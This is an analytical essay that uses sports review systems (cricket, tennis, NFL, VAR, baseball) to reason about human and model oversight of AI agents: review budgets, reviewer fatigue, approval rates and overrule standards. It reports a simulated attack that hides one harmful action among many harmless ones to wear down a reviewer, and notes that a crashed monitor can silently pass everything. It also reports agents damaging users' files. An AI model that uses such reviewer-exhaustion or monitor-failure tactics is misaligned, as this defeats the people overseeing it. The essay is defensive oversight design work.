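Once D reaches L + F, a request for review is worth making even if it has no chance of succeeding. The operator can discourage such requests by raising F, making the review faster, or letting easily reversed actions go ahead during review.

### Expiry and renewal

Unused reviews usually expire at the end of a match or set, so people will probably ask more freely as the end approaches. An allowance that renews often therefore prevents hoarding but produces a burst of weak requests before each renewal.

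Test cricket had such a rule from 2013 to 2017, when each team got its reviews back after 80 overs of an innings (an over is six balls). Davis looked at innings of more than 100 overs and found that teams used reviews at a steady rate for the first 60 overs. The rate rose by about a third between overs 70 and 80, as teams began to use reviews that they were about to get back. Between overs 80 and 90, it was nearly double the rate before over 70.

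The first rise fits the theory well. The second is harder to interpret, because the fielding captain may also take a new ball after 80 overs, and a new ball tends to bring more appeals.

Davis adds that the success rate fell by "10 to 15%" after the change. This is a relative fall, since in the yearly figures about 27% of reviews succeeded in the four years before the rule and about 23% in the next three, a drop of roughly four percentage points. Reviews rose from about 9.0 to 9.7 per match, while overturned decisions fell from 2.4 to 2.2. The extra reviews do not seem to have corrected more errors, though umpires and teams also changed over those years.

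If an operator renews every user's review allowance at midnight, reviewers can expect a rush of weak requests late in the evening. Restoring reviews one at a time, up to a fixed maximum and at different hours for different users, would spread the work out.

### Sharing a budget

Suppose two users watch an agent one after the other, for ten steps each. With one refundable review each, they correct a total of 1.50 errors. If they share the two reviews and use them as one careful person would, they correct 1.71, because the second user can use a review the first didn't need.

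If the first user ignores the second and treats both reviews as their own, the total is still 1.64, which is better than with separate budgets. But the first user corrects 0.94 errors and the second only 0.69, and in about one case in six the second user has no review at all. Sharing raises the total but makes protection less equal, even when nobody requests a review of an action they think is probably fine.

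Baseball teams have this problem with their shared challenges. The NFL avoids it by giving all of a team's challenges to one person, the head coach, but the results then depend heavily on who the coach is. NFL (2019) found that, among former coaches, Mike Holmgren made 0.28 challenges per game and Mike Shanahan made 0.52. Jim Caldwell won 63% of his challenges and Norv Turner won 27%. A department that shares reviews of an agent's work could guarantee each person one review and pool the rest.

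### What reviews cost in money and time

In a news release from Ulster University, the economist Vani Borooah estimated that the equipment for cricket's review system cost about $60,000 a day, or $300,000 for a five-day Test. In the first Test of the 2013 Ashes series between England and Australia, the system raised the share of correct decisions from 93.1% to 95.8%. Borooah called this gain minuscule for the cost and suggested spending the money on training and finding better umpires.

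The gain looks larger as a share of errors, since review removed about two in five. But Davis's figures show about 2.4 overturned decisions per Test in those years, so each correction cost roughly $125,000.

That is a reason to question the system, but not to ration reviews within it. The cameras cost the same whether teams ask for five reviews or fifteen, so an extra review adds only a delay. When humans review an AI agent, however, most of the expense is the reviewer's time, so every request adds to the expense.

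Delays depend a lot on how the reviewer works. TSN reports that the average NFL review took 2 minutes 20 seconds early in the 2023 season and 1 minute 25 seconds early in 2025, when officials were settling more of the obvious cases without consulting the referee. At the 2025 average, one more challenge per team would add less than three minutes to a game. Davis has suggested a time limit for cricket reviews, such as 90 seconds, after which the original decision would stand and the team would keep its review.

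A central review office can also be overloaded. Kahler (2026), in *Payton, Vrabel express concern over replay errors in early games*, reports that the NFL regretted five of its 171 replay decisions in 2025. Four of the five came in early-afternoon games, when as many as nine may be under way, and a league executive blamed the volume. This is weak evidence, because if half of all replay decisions came from those games, at least four of the five mistakes would fall there by chance about 19% of the time.

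### How carefully people approve

Many AI agents ask a person's permission before they run a command, and people nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

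In a direct test described in the second report, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own monitor. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, and people guarding their own work might do better.

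There is evidence of harm in ordinary use too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For instance, it might name a script without showing which files the script would change.

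Slower, more deliberate review also seems to weaken, though less dramatically. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

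Yu and colleagues take the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers read less carefully, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, and better code needs fewer comments. Settling the question would require counting the errors that reviewers missed.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A system that uses past approvals to learn which actions to allow could therefore learn to allow actions that people approved out of fatigue.

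### A model of the reviewer's capacity

If each request makes the reviewer a little less careful, beyond some point more requests could reduce safety. Turan (2026) modelled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The model's reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With C at 25, this happens at the 65th review.

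Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled agent actions, chosen to be difficult, and varied the share sent to the reviewer.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the result follows from that assumption. The best share to escalate would be different for another reviewer or set of actions. Turan says that a study of real reviewers is still needed.

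The formula also implies that the order of reviews matters. Even the model's exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so an extra review at the end of the day can only help. Extra requests do harm when routine ones arrive before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's attention. The reviewer can avoid this by taking the riskiest items first if the work can wait, as a batch of overnight code changes can, but not if the agent needs to run a command immediately.

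An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with C at 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions against a cautious monitor that escalated 88% of routine actions. Against a monitor that escalated 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, as the model predicts, but even at the start they caught only 17%. Cutting the number of prompts in a session is therefore not enough. The remaining prompts should also show what the command will do and whether it can be undone. Some of the testers' carelessness may have come from years of clicking through prompts, in which case fewer prompts over many months could help more than this test suggests.

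*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, scheduling reviews for when people are alert, and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from. An operator can find out how many reviews a person can do well by inserting harmless test actions that look dangerous and noting when the person starts to miss them.

### Reviews outside the budget

A tennis player with no challenges left may lose a point to a bad call, which is tolerable. But it would be reckless to let an agent delete a customer database without review because its user had wasted three review requests on formatting.

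Leagues already exempt some decisions from the budget. NFL replay officials, not coaches, start reviews of scoring plays, turnovers, failed fourth downs, ejections and anything after the two-minute warning. The league moved scoring plays out of the challenge system in 2011 and turnovers in 2012, according to Football Zebras' *At halfway point replay reversals soar* (2018). In hockey, the league automatically reviews any play in the final minute or overtime that a coach could otherwise have challenged, as Scouting the Refs' *Coach’s Challenges for 2025-26 Regular Season* explains. Errors in these situations matter most or leave the least time to recover.

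The NFL also corrects some clear errors before a coach has to use a challenge. The NFL's *Replay Assistance Rule* advises coaches to hold the challenge flag until the time for these corrections has passed. An agent's operator could likewise run automatic checks before a user decides whether to use a review request.

For an agent, the exempt list should depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code's automatic mode also forbids some actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

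Mandatory review is worthwhile when p × r × E is greater than c, where p is the chance that the action is disastrous, r the chance that the reviewer catches it, E the harm and c the reviewer's time. Suppose a review takes five minutes, and one command in 10,000 would destroy data that takes 10,000 hours to rebuild. A reviewer who catches every dangerous command saves an average of 60 minutes per review. One who catches 17% saves about ten minutes, and one who catches 5% saves only three, less than the review takes. Adding mandatory reviews to a tired person's queue can therefore waste time without removing the danger.

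The operator should reserve time for mandatory reviews before allowing any others. If agents need ten mandatory reviews a day on average, at random times, and the operator reserves time for 16, more than 16 will be needed on about one day in 37. On those days, any actions still unreviewed should wait.

In sport, the original decision stands once the review requests run out, because the match has to continue. An agent can usually stop instead. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent has to ask a person after its monitor has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the program ends if nobody is there to ask.

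## When a review should overturn the decision

A reviewer can be wrong too, so disagreeing with a decision is not always enough reason to replace it. Sports use three different standards for overturning a decision.

Tennis and baseball replace the call with the measured result, however small the margin. If Hawk-Eye puts a tennis ball one millimetre inside the line, the ball is in. Cricket lets the umpire's leg-before-wicket decision stand when ball tracking puts the ball within a set margin, under a rule called *umpire's call*. In association football, IFAB's rules keep the referee's decision unless there was a "clear and obvious error".

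"Clear and obvious" has no numerical threshold, so the standard can drift without anyone being able to prove it. STV News reports that some supporters think VAR has become too forensic. beIN SPORTS's *UEFA Tightens VAR Guidelines to Reduce Match Interruptions* reports that European refereeing officials have agreed to keep to the original standard in 2026–27. Delay also matters for corner kicks. IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* lets competitions review a corner that the referee has clearly awarded wrongly, but only if the correction is immediate and does not hold up the restart.

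### One leg-before-wicket review

Suppose a ball bounces, hits the batter's pad, and the umpire says not out. The fielding captain asks for a review. The third umpire first checks that the delivery was legal and that the ball did not touch the bat before the pad. Under the ICC's *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*, the tracking system then supplies three facts:

1. **Pitching.** The centre of the ball bounced in line with the stumps. If it had bounced outside the line on the batter's leg side, the batter would be not out. This step has no margin.
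2. **Impact.** The centre of the ball was in line with the stumps when it hit the pad. If only part of the ball had been in line, the result would be umpire's call.
3. **Wicket.** The projected path takes the centre of the ball 20 mm outside the outer stump. A cricket ball is about 72 mm wide, so its edge would still have hit the stump. Because the centre misses, the result is umpire's call.

The batter therefore stays not out, although the tracking shows the ball hitting the stumps. The fielding side keeps its review. If the umpire had said out and the batter had asked for the review, the batter would be out, and the batting side would keep its review.

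The table gives the result for different projected paths past the side of the stumps, when pitching and impact are both in line.

| Centre of the ball | Tracking result | Umpire said out, batter asks | Umpire said not out, fielders ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the outer edge of the stumps | Hitting | Out; review lost | Changed to out; review kept |
| Up to about 36 mm outside | Umpire's call | Out; review kept | Not out; review kept |
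| Further outside | Missing | Changed to not out; review kept | Not out; review lost |

Until 2017, a team lost its review in the case shown in the middle row, according to a summary of rule changes from the BCCI, India's cricket board. Teams now keep the review, which is fair to the fielders in this example because they were right that the ball would have hit the stump.

### For and against umpire's call

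Anil Kumble, who chaired the ICC's cricket committee, defended the rule when the committee reviewed it in 2021. His reasons were that tracking has to predict where the ball would have gone, and that reviews should correct clear errors while leaving the umpire in charge (Muthu, 2021, *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*).

Prediction error justifies only part of the rule. *You cannot be serious!* (Collins and Evans, 2008) quotes the director of Hawk-Eye's maker, who put the error within 5 mm in most cases and within 20 mm when the ball hits the pad soon after bouncing. The 36 mm margin is wider than either figure. The rule also applies a margin to the point of impact, although the cameras follow the ball to the pad, leaving almost nothing to predict. An "out" decision has no margin for prediction error at the stumps, so the umpire has to reverse it even if tracking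 shows the ball missing by only 1 mm.

Another ICC rule deals with prediction error more directly. If the ball hits the pad three metres or more from the stumps, a "not out" decision stands even when tracking shows a full hit. The same applies beyond two and a half metres if the ball travelled less than 40 cm between bouncing and hitting the pad. In these cases the system has to project the ball's path a long way or has seen little of it after the bounce.

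The rest of the margin protects the umpire's judgement and, mostly, the batter. Umpires have traditionally given batters the benefit of the doubt. Collins and Evans mention an argument that taking Hawk-Eye's projections at face value would lead to so many more dismissals that matches would be much shorter.

The main objection to umpire's call is that two balls on the same path can have opposite results. The Hindu's *What changes has the ICC made* describes the exasperation of players and supporters at seeing one ball given out and another not out when both were hitting the stumps. *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks* reports that Virat Kohli, then India's captain, wanted the batter to be out if any part of the ball was hitting. The committee kept umpire's call but raised the top of the target area from the bottom of the bails, the small pieces of wood on the stumps, to the top of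 the bails, which made it easier to overturn a "not out" decision on a high ball.

Cricket could treat identical balls alike without adopting Kohli's rule by requiring the centre of the ball to be hitting the stumps, whatever the umpire had said. Collins and Evans suggest something similar, a smaller virtual set of stumps that keeps the benefit of the doubt. But this would discard the umpire's opinion, which is a loss if umpires judge close balls better than chance.

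### How sure the reviewer should be

Suppose a decision has only two possible answers. The decision-maker is right with probability p, the reviewer is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The original decision is wrong and the reviewer right with probability (1 − p)r, and the reverse holds with probability p(1 − r). If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the reviewer should overturn when

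(1 − p)r > p(1 − r),

which simplifies to r > p. Take 100 decisions by a decision-maker who is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time.

| | Original decision right | Original decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agrees | 72 | 2 |
| Reviewer disagrees | 18 | 8 |

Out of 100 decisions, a reviewer who overturns every one they disagree with corrects 8 errors but reverses 18 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. When the reviewer disagrees with the original decision, the original is right 69% of the time.

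Unequal harm changes the answer. Let M be the harm from leaving a wrong decision in place and S the harm from spoiling a right one. The reviewer should overturn when

(1 − p)r × M > p(1 − r) × S.

With these figures, M has to be more than 2.25 times S. Suppose an agent wants to delete a directory and the reviewer objects. If a wrong deletion does ten times as much harm as a needless stop, the reviewer should stop it, because 8 × 10 is more than 18. Now suppose a monitor that is right 90% of the time has blocked the deletion, and the same reviewer wants to lift the block. Lifting a correct block is now the more harmful mistake, and 8 is less than 18 × 10, so the block should stand. An operator can therefore trust a reviewer to stop an agent but not to let it proceed.

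The value of p must be estimated from the decisions that reach review, not from all decisions. Baseball umpires were right on about 93% of pitches in 2025 but on only 46% of the calls that players challenged in 2026. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time in both groups and disagrees with the umpire, the reviewer should defer on a randomly chosen pitch but overrule the umpire on a challenged one. For the same reason, overturning an agent's action should require stronger evidence in a random audit than in a review requested by a well-informed user.

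The case for overturning is even weaker when the reviewer and the decision-maker make the same mistakes. Suppose the reviewer is still right 80% of the time but repeats the decision-maker's mistake on five of the ten wrong decisions. The reviewer would then correct only five errors and overturn 15 correct decisions, so the original decision is right in 75% of their disagreements.

A reviewer who is less accurate on average than the decision-maker can still help if they know when their evidence is strong. Suppose the reviewer sees half of the 100 decisions clearly and is right about 98% of those, but only 62% of the rest. Their average is still 80%. If the decision-maker's errors are spread evenly between the two halves, a reviewer who overturns only in clear cases corrects 4.9 errors and spoils 0.9 correct decisions, which raises accuracy to 94%. This is the best argument for a "clear and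 obvious" standard, though the standard also leaves some errors uncorrected, such as the 29 in 2025–26 where the Premier League's panel thought VAR was right not to intervene.

### The error in Hawk-Eye's measurements

Hawk-Eye's website once gave its average error in tennis as 3.6 mm, without showing how the errors were distributed. Collins and Evans calculated that if the errors followed a bell curve, about one measurement in 20 would be off by more than 9 mm, and one in 100 by more than 11.7 mm. *Fault or Future?* (Bourne, 2025) gives a more recent average error of 2.2 mm.

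We can use the same assumption to calculate the chance that a ball Hawk-Eye calls "in" was really "out", if the newer figure is also an average and the ball was equally likely to land anywhere close to the line.

| Hawk-Eye shows the ball in by | Chance it was out, average error 3.6 mm | Chance it was out, average error 2.2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 41% | 36% |
| 5 mm | 13% | 3.5% |
| 10 mm | 1.3% | 0.01% |

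In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call on a shot by Rafael Nadal after it measured the ball as in by 1 mm. On these figures, the verdict was only a little more reliable than a coin toss, but it was still better than the line judge's call. Line judges locate a bounce only to within about 40 mm, so their opinion on a ball that close is worth almost nothing. Tennis can reasonably let the measurement replace the call because the reviewer is much more accurate than the original decision-maker, even when neither is reliable.

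The weakness of tennis's standard is that it leaves no room for other evidence. At a 2007 tournament in Dubai, Hawk-Eye called a ball in although the ball's mark on the court appeared to be outside the line. Nadal, the chair umpire and even Mikhail Youzhny, who had challenged the original call, thought it was out, but the umpire had to accept Hawk-Eye's ruling.

Collins and Evans worried less about the errors than about how the broadcasts hid them. A computer reconstruction looks like a film of what happened, and at the 2008 Australian Open viewers had no ordinary replay to compare it with. They wanted each verdict to include a confidence level or a circle of possible positions. For very uncertain calls, they suggested replaying the point or letting the umpire decide. Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* lists a later paper of theirs whose title says that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and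 tennis uses it badly. But even in cricket, the ICC rules forbid the third umpire to state probabilities and require "inconclusive" when the evidence is not good enough.

Testing could also have been more demanding. The International Tennis Federation told Collins and Evans that its evaluations used roughly 100 bounces, and about one in ten landed within 5 mm of the line. Within that distance, a system could make a wrong call and still pass if its measurement was off by no more than 10 mm. Similarly, an operator who tests a reviewer mostly on easy cases will learn little about how it handles disputed ones.

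Collins and Evans also proposed that decision aids should reproduce officials' systematic errors while reducing their random ones. By that principle, the ball in the Wimbledon final should have been called out, because people would see it as out. This makes some sense in a game, where the way officials have always applied a rule becomes part of the rule. It is a poor principle for reviewing AI agents, because it would leave systematic errors, such as repeatedly paying the wrong tax, uncorrected.

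### When the reviewer stops working

BBC's *'Human error'* reports that at Wimbledon in 2025, the tournament's first year without line judges, an operator mistakenly switched off the tracking system on part of one side of Centre Court for one game. The system missed three calls. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, did not know it was off but made two of them himself. On the third, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova saw Sonay Kartal's shot land long and stopped playing. An "out" call would have won Pavlyuchenkova the game. Helwerth instead ordered a replay of the point, and Kartal won the point and then the game, although Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

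The tracking system makes no sound when a ball is in, so when it stopped working, every shot appeared to be in. Goal-line technology failed in the same way in a 2020 Premier League match. According to Bourne, an obstruction kept it from registering a clear goal, and the referee received no alert. An AI monitor that crashes could likewise let every action through because it raises no objections. The operator can prevent this by making the agent wait for explicit approval and by regularly sending the monitor an action it should block.

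Under Wimbledon's rules, if the system fails, the chair umpire makes the call, and if the umpire cannot tell, the players replay the point. After one failure, the organisers removed operators' ability to turn off tracking by hand, according to Morse, in *Wimbledon hit with electronic line call controversy*. That fixed only one cause, and two days later the system called a fault mid-rally in another match. A shared reviewer can also fail everywhere at once, whereas a line judge's lapse affects one court. In June 2026, a failure stopped play on every court in Wimbledon qualifying, as Reuters reported in the Saudi newspaper Arriyadiyah.

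A reviewer can also make a decision with part of the evidence missing. In a 2013 Test match, the third umpire gave Jonathan Trott out lbw on review, although Trott and the on-field umpire both seemed convinced that the ball had hit the bat first, which would have made him not out. Hot Spot, a heat camera that can show such contact, had failed, as adam (2013) recounts on a University of Nottingham blog. The ICC rules now require the third umpire to tell the on-field umpire when technology is missing, and the match referee may restore a review that a team lost because of a technical failure. A person or model reviewing an agent's work should also report any files or logs they could not open, because finding no sign of a problem means little if the evidence was unavailable.

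### Letting one model overrule another

Few of an agent's decisions have a reviewer as accurate as Hawk-Eye. The reviewer may be a hurried person who tires during the day, or another language model. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, reviewed proposals under different rules about when their recommendations would take effect.

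In the first set of 96 tasks, an agent chose one of seven policies. It had to pick the one that suited everyone best among those that met a minimum condition for a protected group. In the second set, it chose among seven portfolios of public projects, subject to limits on cost and coverage. For each task, Ali supplied three proposals for review: the correct one, one that broke a condition, and one that met the conditions but was not the best.

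Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal. The table shows how often this spoiled a correct proposal and how often it turned an acceptable one into the best one. The last column combines the two rates into a threshold. Among proposals that meet the conditions, the broad rule does more good than harm only if the share already correct is below that threshold.

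| Task and reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled | Acceptable proposals made best | Broad rule helps below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 2.3% |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 6.6% |
| Portfolios, Qwen | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 | 46.2% |
| Portfolios, Mistral | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 | 68.3% |

Mistral was useful for reviewing portfolios when most proposals needed improving. But if 90% of an agent's proposals were correct and the other 10% were acceptable, Mistral would make about 37 out of 100 worse and improve about nine.

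Ali compared this with an "evidence gate", under which a replacement took effect only if the reviewer correctly recorded that the proposal broke a condition and that the replacement met it. A program checked the record against the task's data. By design, the gate preserved every correct proposal, and it lost almost none of the corrections to proposals that broke a condition. It also blocked every improvement in the third column of the table, because reviewers could not change an acceptable proposal.

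When the models made their own policy proposals, Qwen got 8 of 96 right and Mistral got 4. Under the broad rule, Qwen's review corrected 2 wrong answers and spoiled 7 correct ones, while Mistral's corrected 6 and spoiled all 4. Under the gate, Qwen's review corrected 1 and spoiled none, and Mistral's changed nothing. Mistral ended with two more correct answers under the broad rule than under the gate because it had only 4 correct answers to spoil.

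Perhaps the reviewers made so many changes because the form always prompted them to recommend something. Ali tested this on 48 of the policy tasks by letting them retain, replace or escalate each proposal. Qwen then kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the condition. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any cases. Giving a reviewer the option to escalate is therefore not enough, and an operator should check whether the reviewer ever uses it.

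The models were small and bad at the task, and each reviewed proposals under artificial conditions with only seven options. Stronger models may overturn far fewer correct decisions. The experiments still show why an operator should measure both how often a reviewer corrects wrong decisions and how often it overturns correct ones, on cases like those the agent will face. A single accuracy score can hide the fact that a reviewer changes almost every decision.

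They also suggest separating the power to stop an action from the power to replace it. A tennis call has two possible answers, so a reviewer who knows that one is wrong knows the other is right. An agent usually has many options. In the test with three choices, 48 proposals broke the condition. Mistral replaced 47 of them with ones that met it, but found the best policy in only nine cases. Such a reviewer could reasonably be allowed to reject an action and send it back with reasons, leaving the agent or a person to choose what to do instead.

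Ali suggests letting a reviewer act alone on violations that a program can verify and sending other changes to a person or a further vote, though the experiments did not test this. This approach also depends on someone having written down the right conditions for the program to check. If the program checks only that a payment is within budget, a reviewer who notices that the money is going to the wrong supplier has no authority to stop it alone.

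## How the prospect of review changes the decision-maker

Umpires may make different calls when they know players can challenge them. In the early years of tennis challenges, players contested only about 2.6% of points, so a change in how umpires called the other points could matter as much as the corrections made through challenges.

A decision-maker facing review might take more care, or might rely on later correction and try less hard. They might also make fewer errors of the kind that review exposes and more of the other kind, or learn from the decisions that reviewers overturn. Sport provides fairly good evidence of a shift between error types, some evidence of more care and short-lived learning, and very little evidence about reliance.

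### Tennis umpires before and after challenges

Tournaments ran Hawk-Eye for television before they let players use it to challenge calls. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) uses those early recordings to compare umpires with and without the threat of a challenge. The data cover 109 men's matches from seven tournaments without challenges and 589 from 28 tournaments with them.

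Hawk-Eye's records show where each ball landed but not what the umpire called, so the researchers inferred the call from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, the umpire must have treated it as in. The researchers then linked 2,038 challenges to individual points to separate the umpires' own calls from those that Hawk-Eye had corrected. When they checked these links against video of 43 matches, they found that about 5% of challenges were linked to the wrong point.

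Before challenges were introduced, umpires were wrong on 13.9% of balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. Afterwards, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points (8%) lower. Once the researchers allowed for factors such as distance from the line and the score, this fall was small enough to be due to chance. The improvement is clearer for balls 20 to 100 mm from the line, where errors fell from about 9% to 7% on serves and from 8% to 6% on other shots. Umpires could plausibly get more of these calls right by concentrating harder.

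On balls within 20 mm of the line, the main change was in the type of error. Some figures in this table are approximations calculated from the published ones.

| Balls within 20 mm of the line | Before challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Out balls that umpires called in | 25% | 34% |
| In balls that umpires called out | 40% | 36% |
| All calls that were wrong | 33% | 35% |
| Balls that umpires called in | 42.8% | 49.0% |
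| Balls that landed in | 52% | 51% |

Errors on balls just outside the line rose by 34%, or 8.5 percentage points. Almog and colleagues say that umpires called the closest balls "in" 12.6% more often, but they divided the 6.2-point rise by the later rate. Dividing by the earlier rate gives a rise of 14.5%.

Umpires had been calling too many close balls "out", as the visual illusion described earlier would lead them to do. With challenges in place, the share of close balls they called "in" nearly matched the share that landed in. Their calls on these balls were no more accurate, though, because they made fewer wrong "out" calls but more wrong "in" calls.

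The exchange raised the error rate on the closest serves from about 32% to 39% but did not clearly change it on other close shots. Umpires know roughly where a serve will land and already watch that line, so they may have had little extra attention to give.

### Why a wrong "out" became the worse error

Before 2006, wrong "in" and "out" calls in tennis both stood. Challenges made wrong "in" calls much easier to correct than wrong "out" calls. If a player successfully challenges an "in" call, the point ends and the challenger correctly wins it. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, and nobody can restart it from the same position. The umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, then award the point or order a replay. Either decision may infuriate a player, in front of a crowd that has just seen the mistake on a large screen.

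Almog and colleagues estimated how much being overruled mattered to umpires. In their model, a correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, a wrong call that stands is worth 0, and a wrong call that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth 1 + c. An umpire who cared only about the players getting the right result would have a c of 0, because an overturned error would be as good as a correct call. At −1, the umpire's dislike of being overruled cancels out the benefit of the correction. Below −1, the umpire would prefer the error to stand.

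The estimate of c was −0.90 for a wrong "in" and −1.37 for a wrong "out". An overturned "out" is therefore 1.37 worse than a correct call, whereas any wrong call used to be 1 worse. The researchers therefore concluded that umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls.

The 37% applies only to errors that a player successfully challenges. Players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, so the extra weight averaged over all of them is 0.45 × 0.37, or about 17%. For wrong "in" calls, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 4%. An umpire who weighs both errors equally should call a ball out when more than 50% sure. With the new weights, the threshold is

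1.17 / (1.17 + 0.96) = 55%.

Five points is a small change, but many of the closest balls leave an umpire nearly undecided.

The estimate assumes that umpires called more balls in to avoid being overruled. They may instead have learned from overturned calls that they were too quick to say "out". The shift took more than a year to appear fully, which fits learning, but umpires may also have needed time to find out how awkward a wrong "out" had become. Officials had not told umpires to favour "in", and the men's tour did not use Hawk-Eye to grade them in those years. The shift was clear only in the early rounds, where umpires tend to be less skilled. There were too few later tournaments without Hawk-Eye for a comparison group, so other changes over those years could also have contributed.

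Final decisions improved once players could challenge calls. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, calls them "way better" in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024). The published figures suggest that the share of wrong final decisions on balls within 100 mm of a line fell by half, to about 7%. With challenges, umpires were wrong on about 12.8% of these balls, and players challenged roughly 43% of those errors. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting umpires' calls rather than from umpires making fewer mistakes.

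### Whether umpires avoid decisive calls

In *Play it again! A Natural Experiment on Definitivity Avoidance*, Bassetti, Bonini and colleagues argue that wrong "out" calls have a different cause, officials' reluctance to make the decisive call. When a serve lands close to the line and the receiver does not touch it, calling it in gives the server the point at once, whereas calling a first serve out only leads to a second serve. In their view, review reduces this reluctance because a mistake is no longer final.

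They tested the idea on men's Grand Slam matches from 2002 to 2010, comparing courts that adopted Hawk-Eye with courts that did not. They used only pairs of players who had met more than once, to allow for differences in serving ability. Aces, which are legal serves the receiver doesn't touch, made up 7.5% of points on average. In 2007 and 2008, Hawk-Eye raised that share by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points, or two to three aces in a typical match.

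The count includes aces that players won through a challenge. The researchers estimate that challenges could have reversed between 1 and 1.6 calls on serves per match, so corrections might account for much of the increase. They acknowledge that their data do not show how the umpires' own calls changed. The visual illusion would also make umpires miss aces, even if they were not reluctant to decide a point. The result agrees with Almog and colleagues about the direction of the errors on serves, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

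### A smaller strike zone in baseball

Baseball's challenge system gives a second chance to tell more care from a shift between errors. Lee and colleagues studied 4.1 million pitches called by 141 umpires between 2015 and August 2026. For each edge of the strike zone, they modelled the chance of a strike call as

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ)).

Here d is how many inches inside a fixed reference edge the pitch passed, and α is how many inches outside that edge the umpire's own boundary lies. The last term, σ, measures how gradually calls change from balls to strikes around the umpire's boundary. If σ is one inch, a pitch one inch inside that boundary has a 73% chance of being called a strike, and a pitch one inch outside it has a 27% chance. An umpire who becomes stricter about strikes has a lower α, and one who judges location more precisely has a lower σ.

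The size of the called zone and the sharpness of its edges had both been changing for years, so the researchers extended the 2015–2025 trends by a year to estimate what to expect in 2026. The actual 2026 called zone was smaller than expected, overall and at every edge except the top, so it was closer to the automated zone. Sharpness was as expected at all four edges, so umpires had moved their boundary without becoming better than expected at telling pitches apart.

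Umpires called fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, with the rate of this error falling by 33% to 51% across six types of pitch. For four-seam fastballs near an edge, it fell to 25.0%, from an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. The share of pitches inside the zone that umpires called balls mostly changed little. It stayed at about 15% for these fastballs, but rose from 13.3% to 18.1% for changeups, a slower pitch.

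The league also introduced a new definition of the strike zone in 2026. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the new zone and tried to adjust for the old definition. But the new zone and the challenge system took effect together for all umpires, so the study cannot show which one moved the boundary. Some calls counted as errors in earlier seasons may also have been correct under the rule at the time. Baseball is therefore weaker evidence than tennis that the prospect of review causes a shift from one type of error to another.

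Umpires still called their largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and their smallest at no balls and two strikes. But differences linked to a player's reputation shrank in 2026, most clearly for batters. Before then, batters with several All-Star selections got a smaller zone than other batters.

### What umpires learn from an overturn

An umpire learns from an overturn exactly which call was wrong and in which direction. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' later calls in the same game after successful challenges and after failed ones to see whether they used that information.

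After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's strike zone boundary moved outward at the same edge, as it should. The other three edges did not clearly move. After the system changed a strike to a ball, the boundary tended to move inward, but that result could be chance. The researchers detected neither adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, before any new overturn, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

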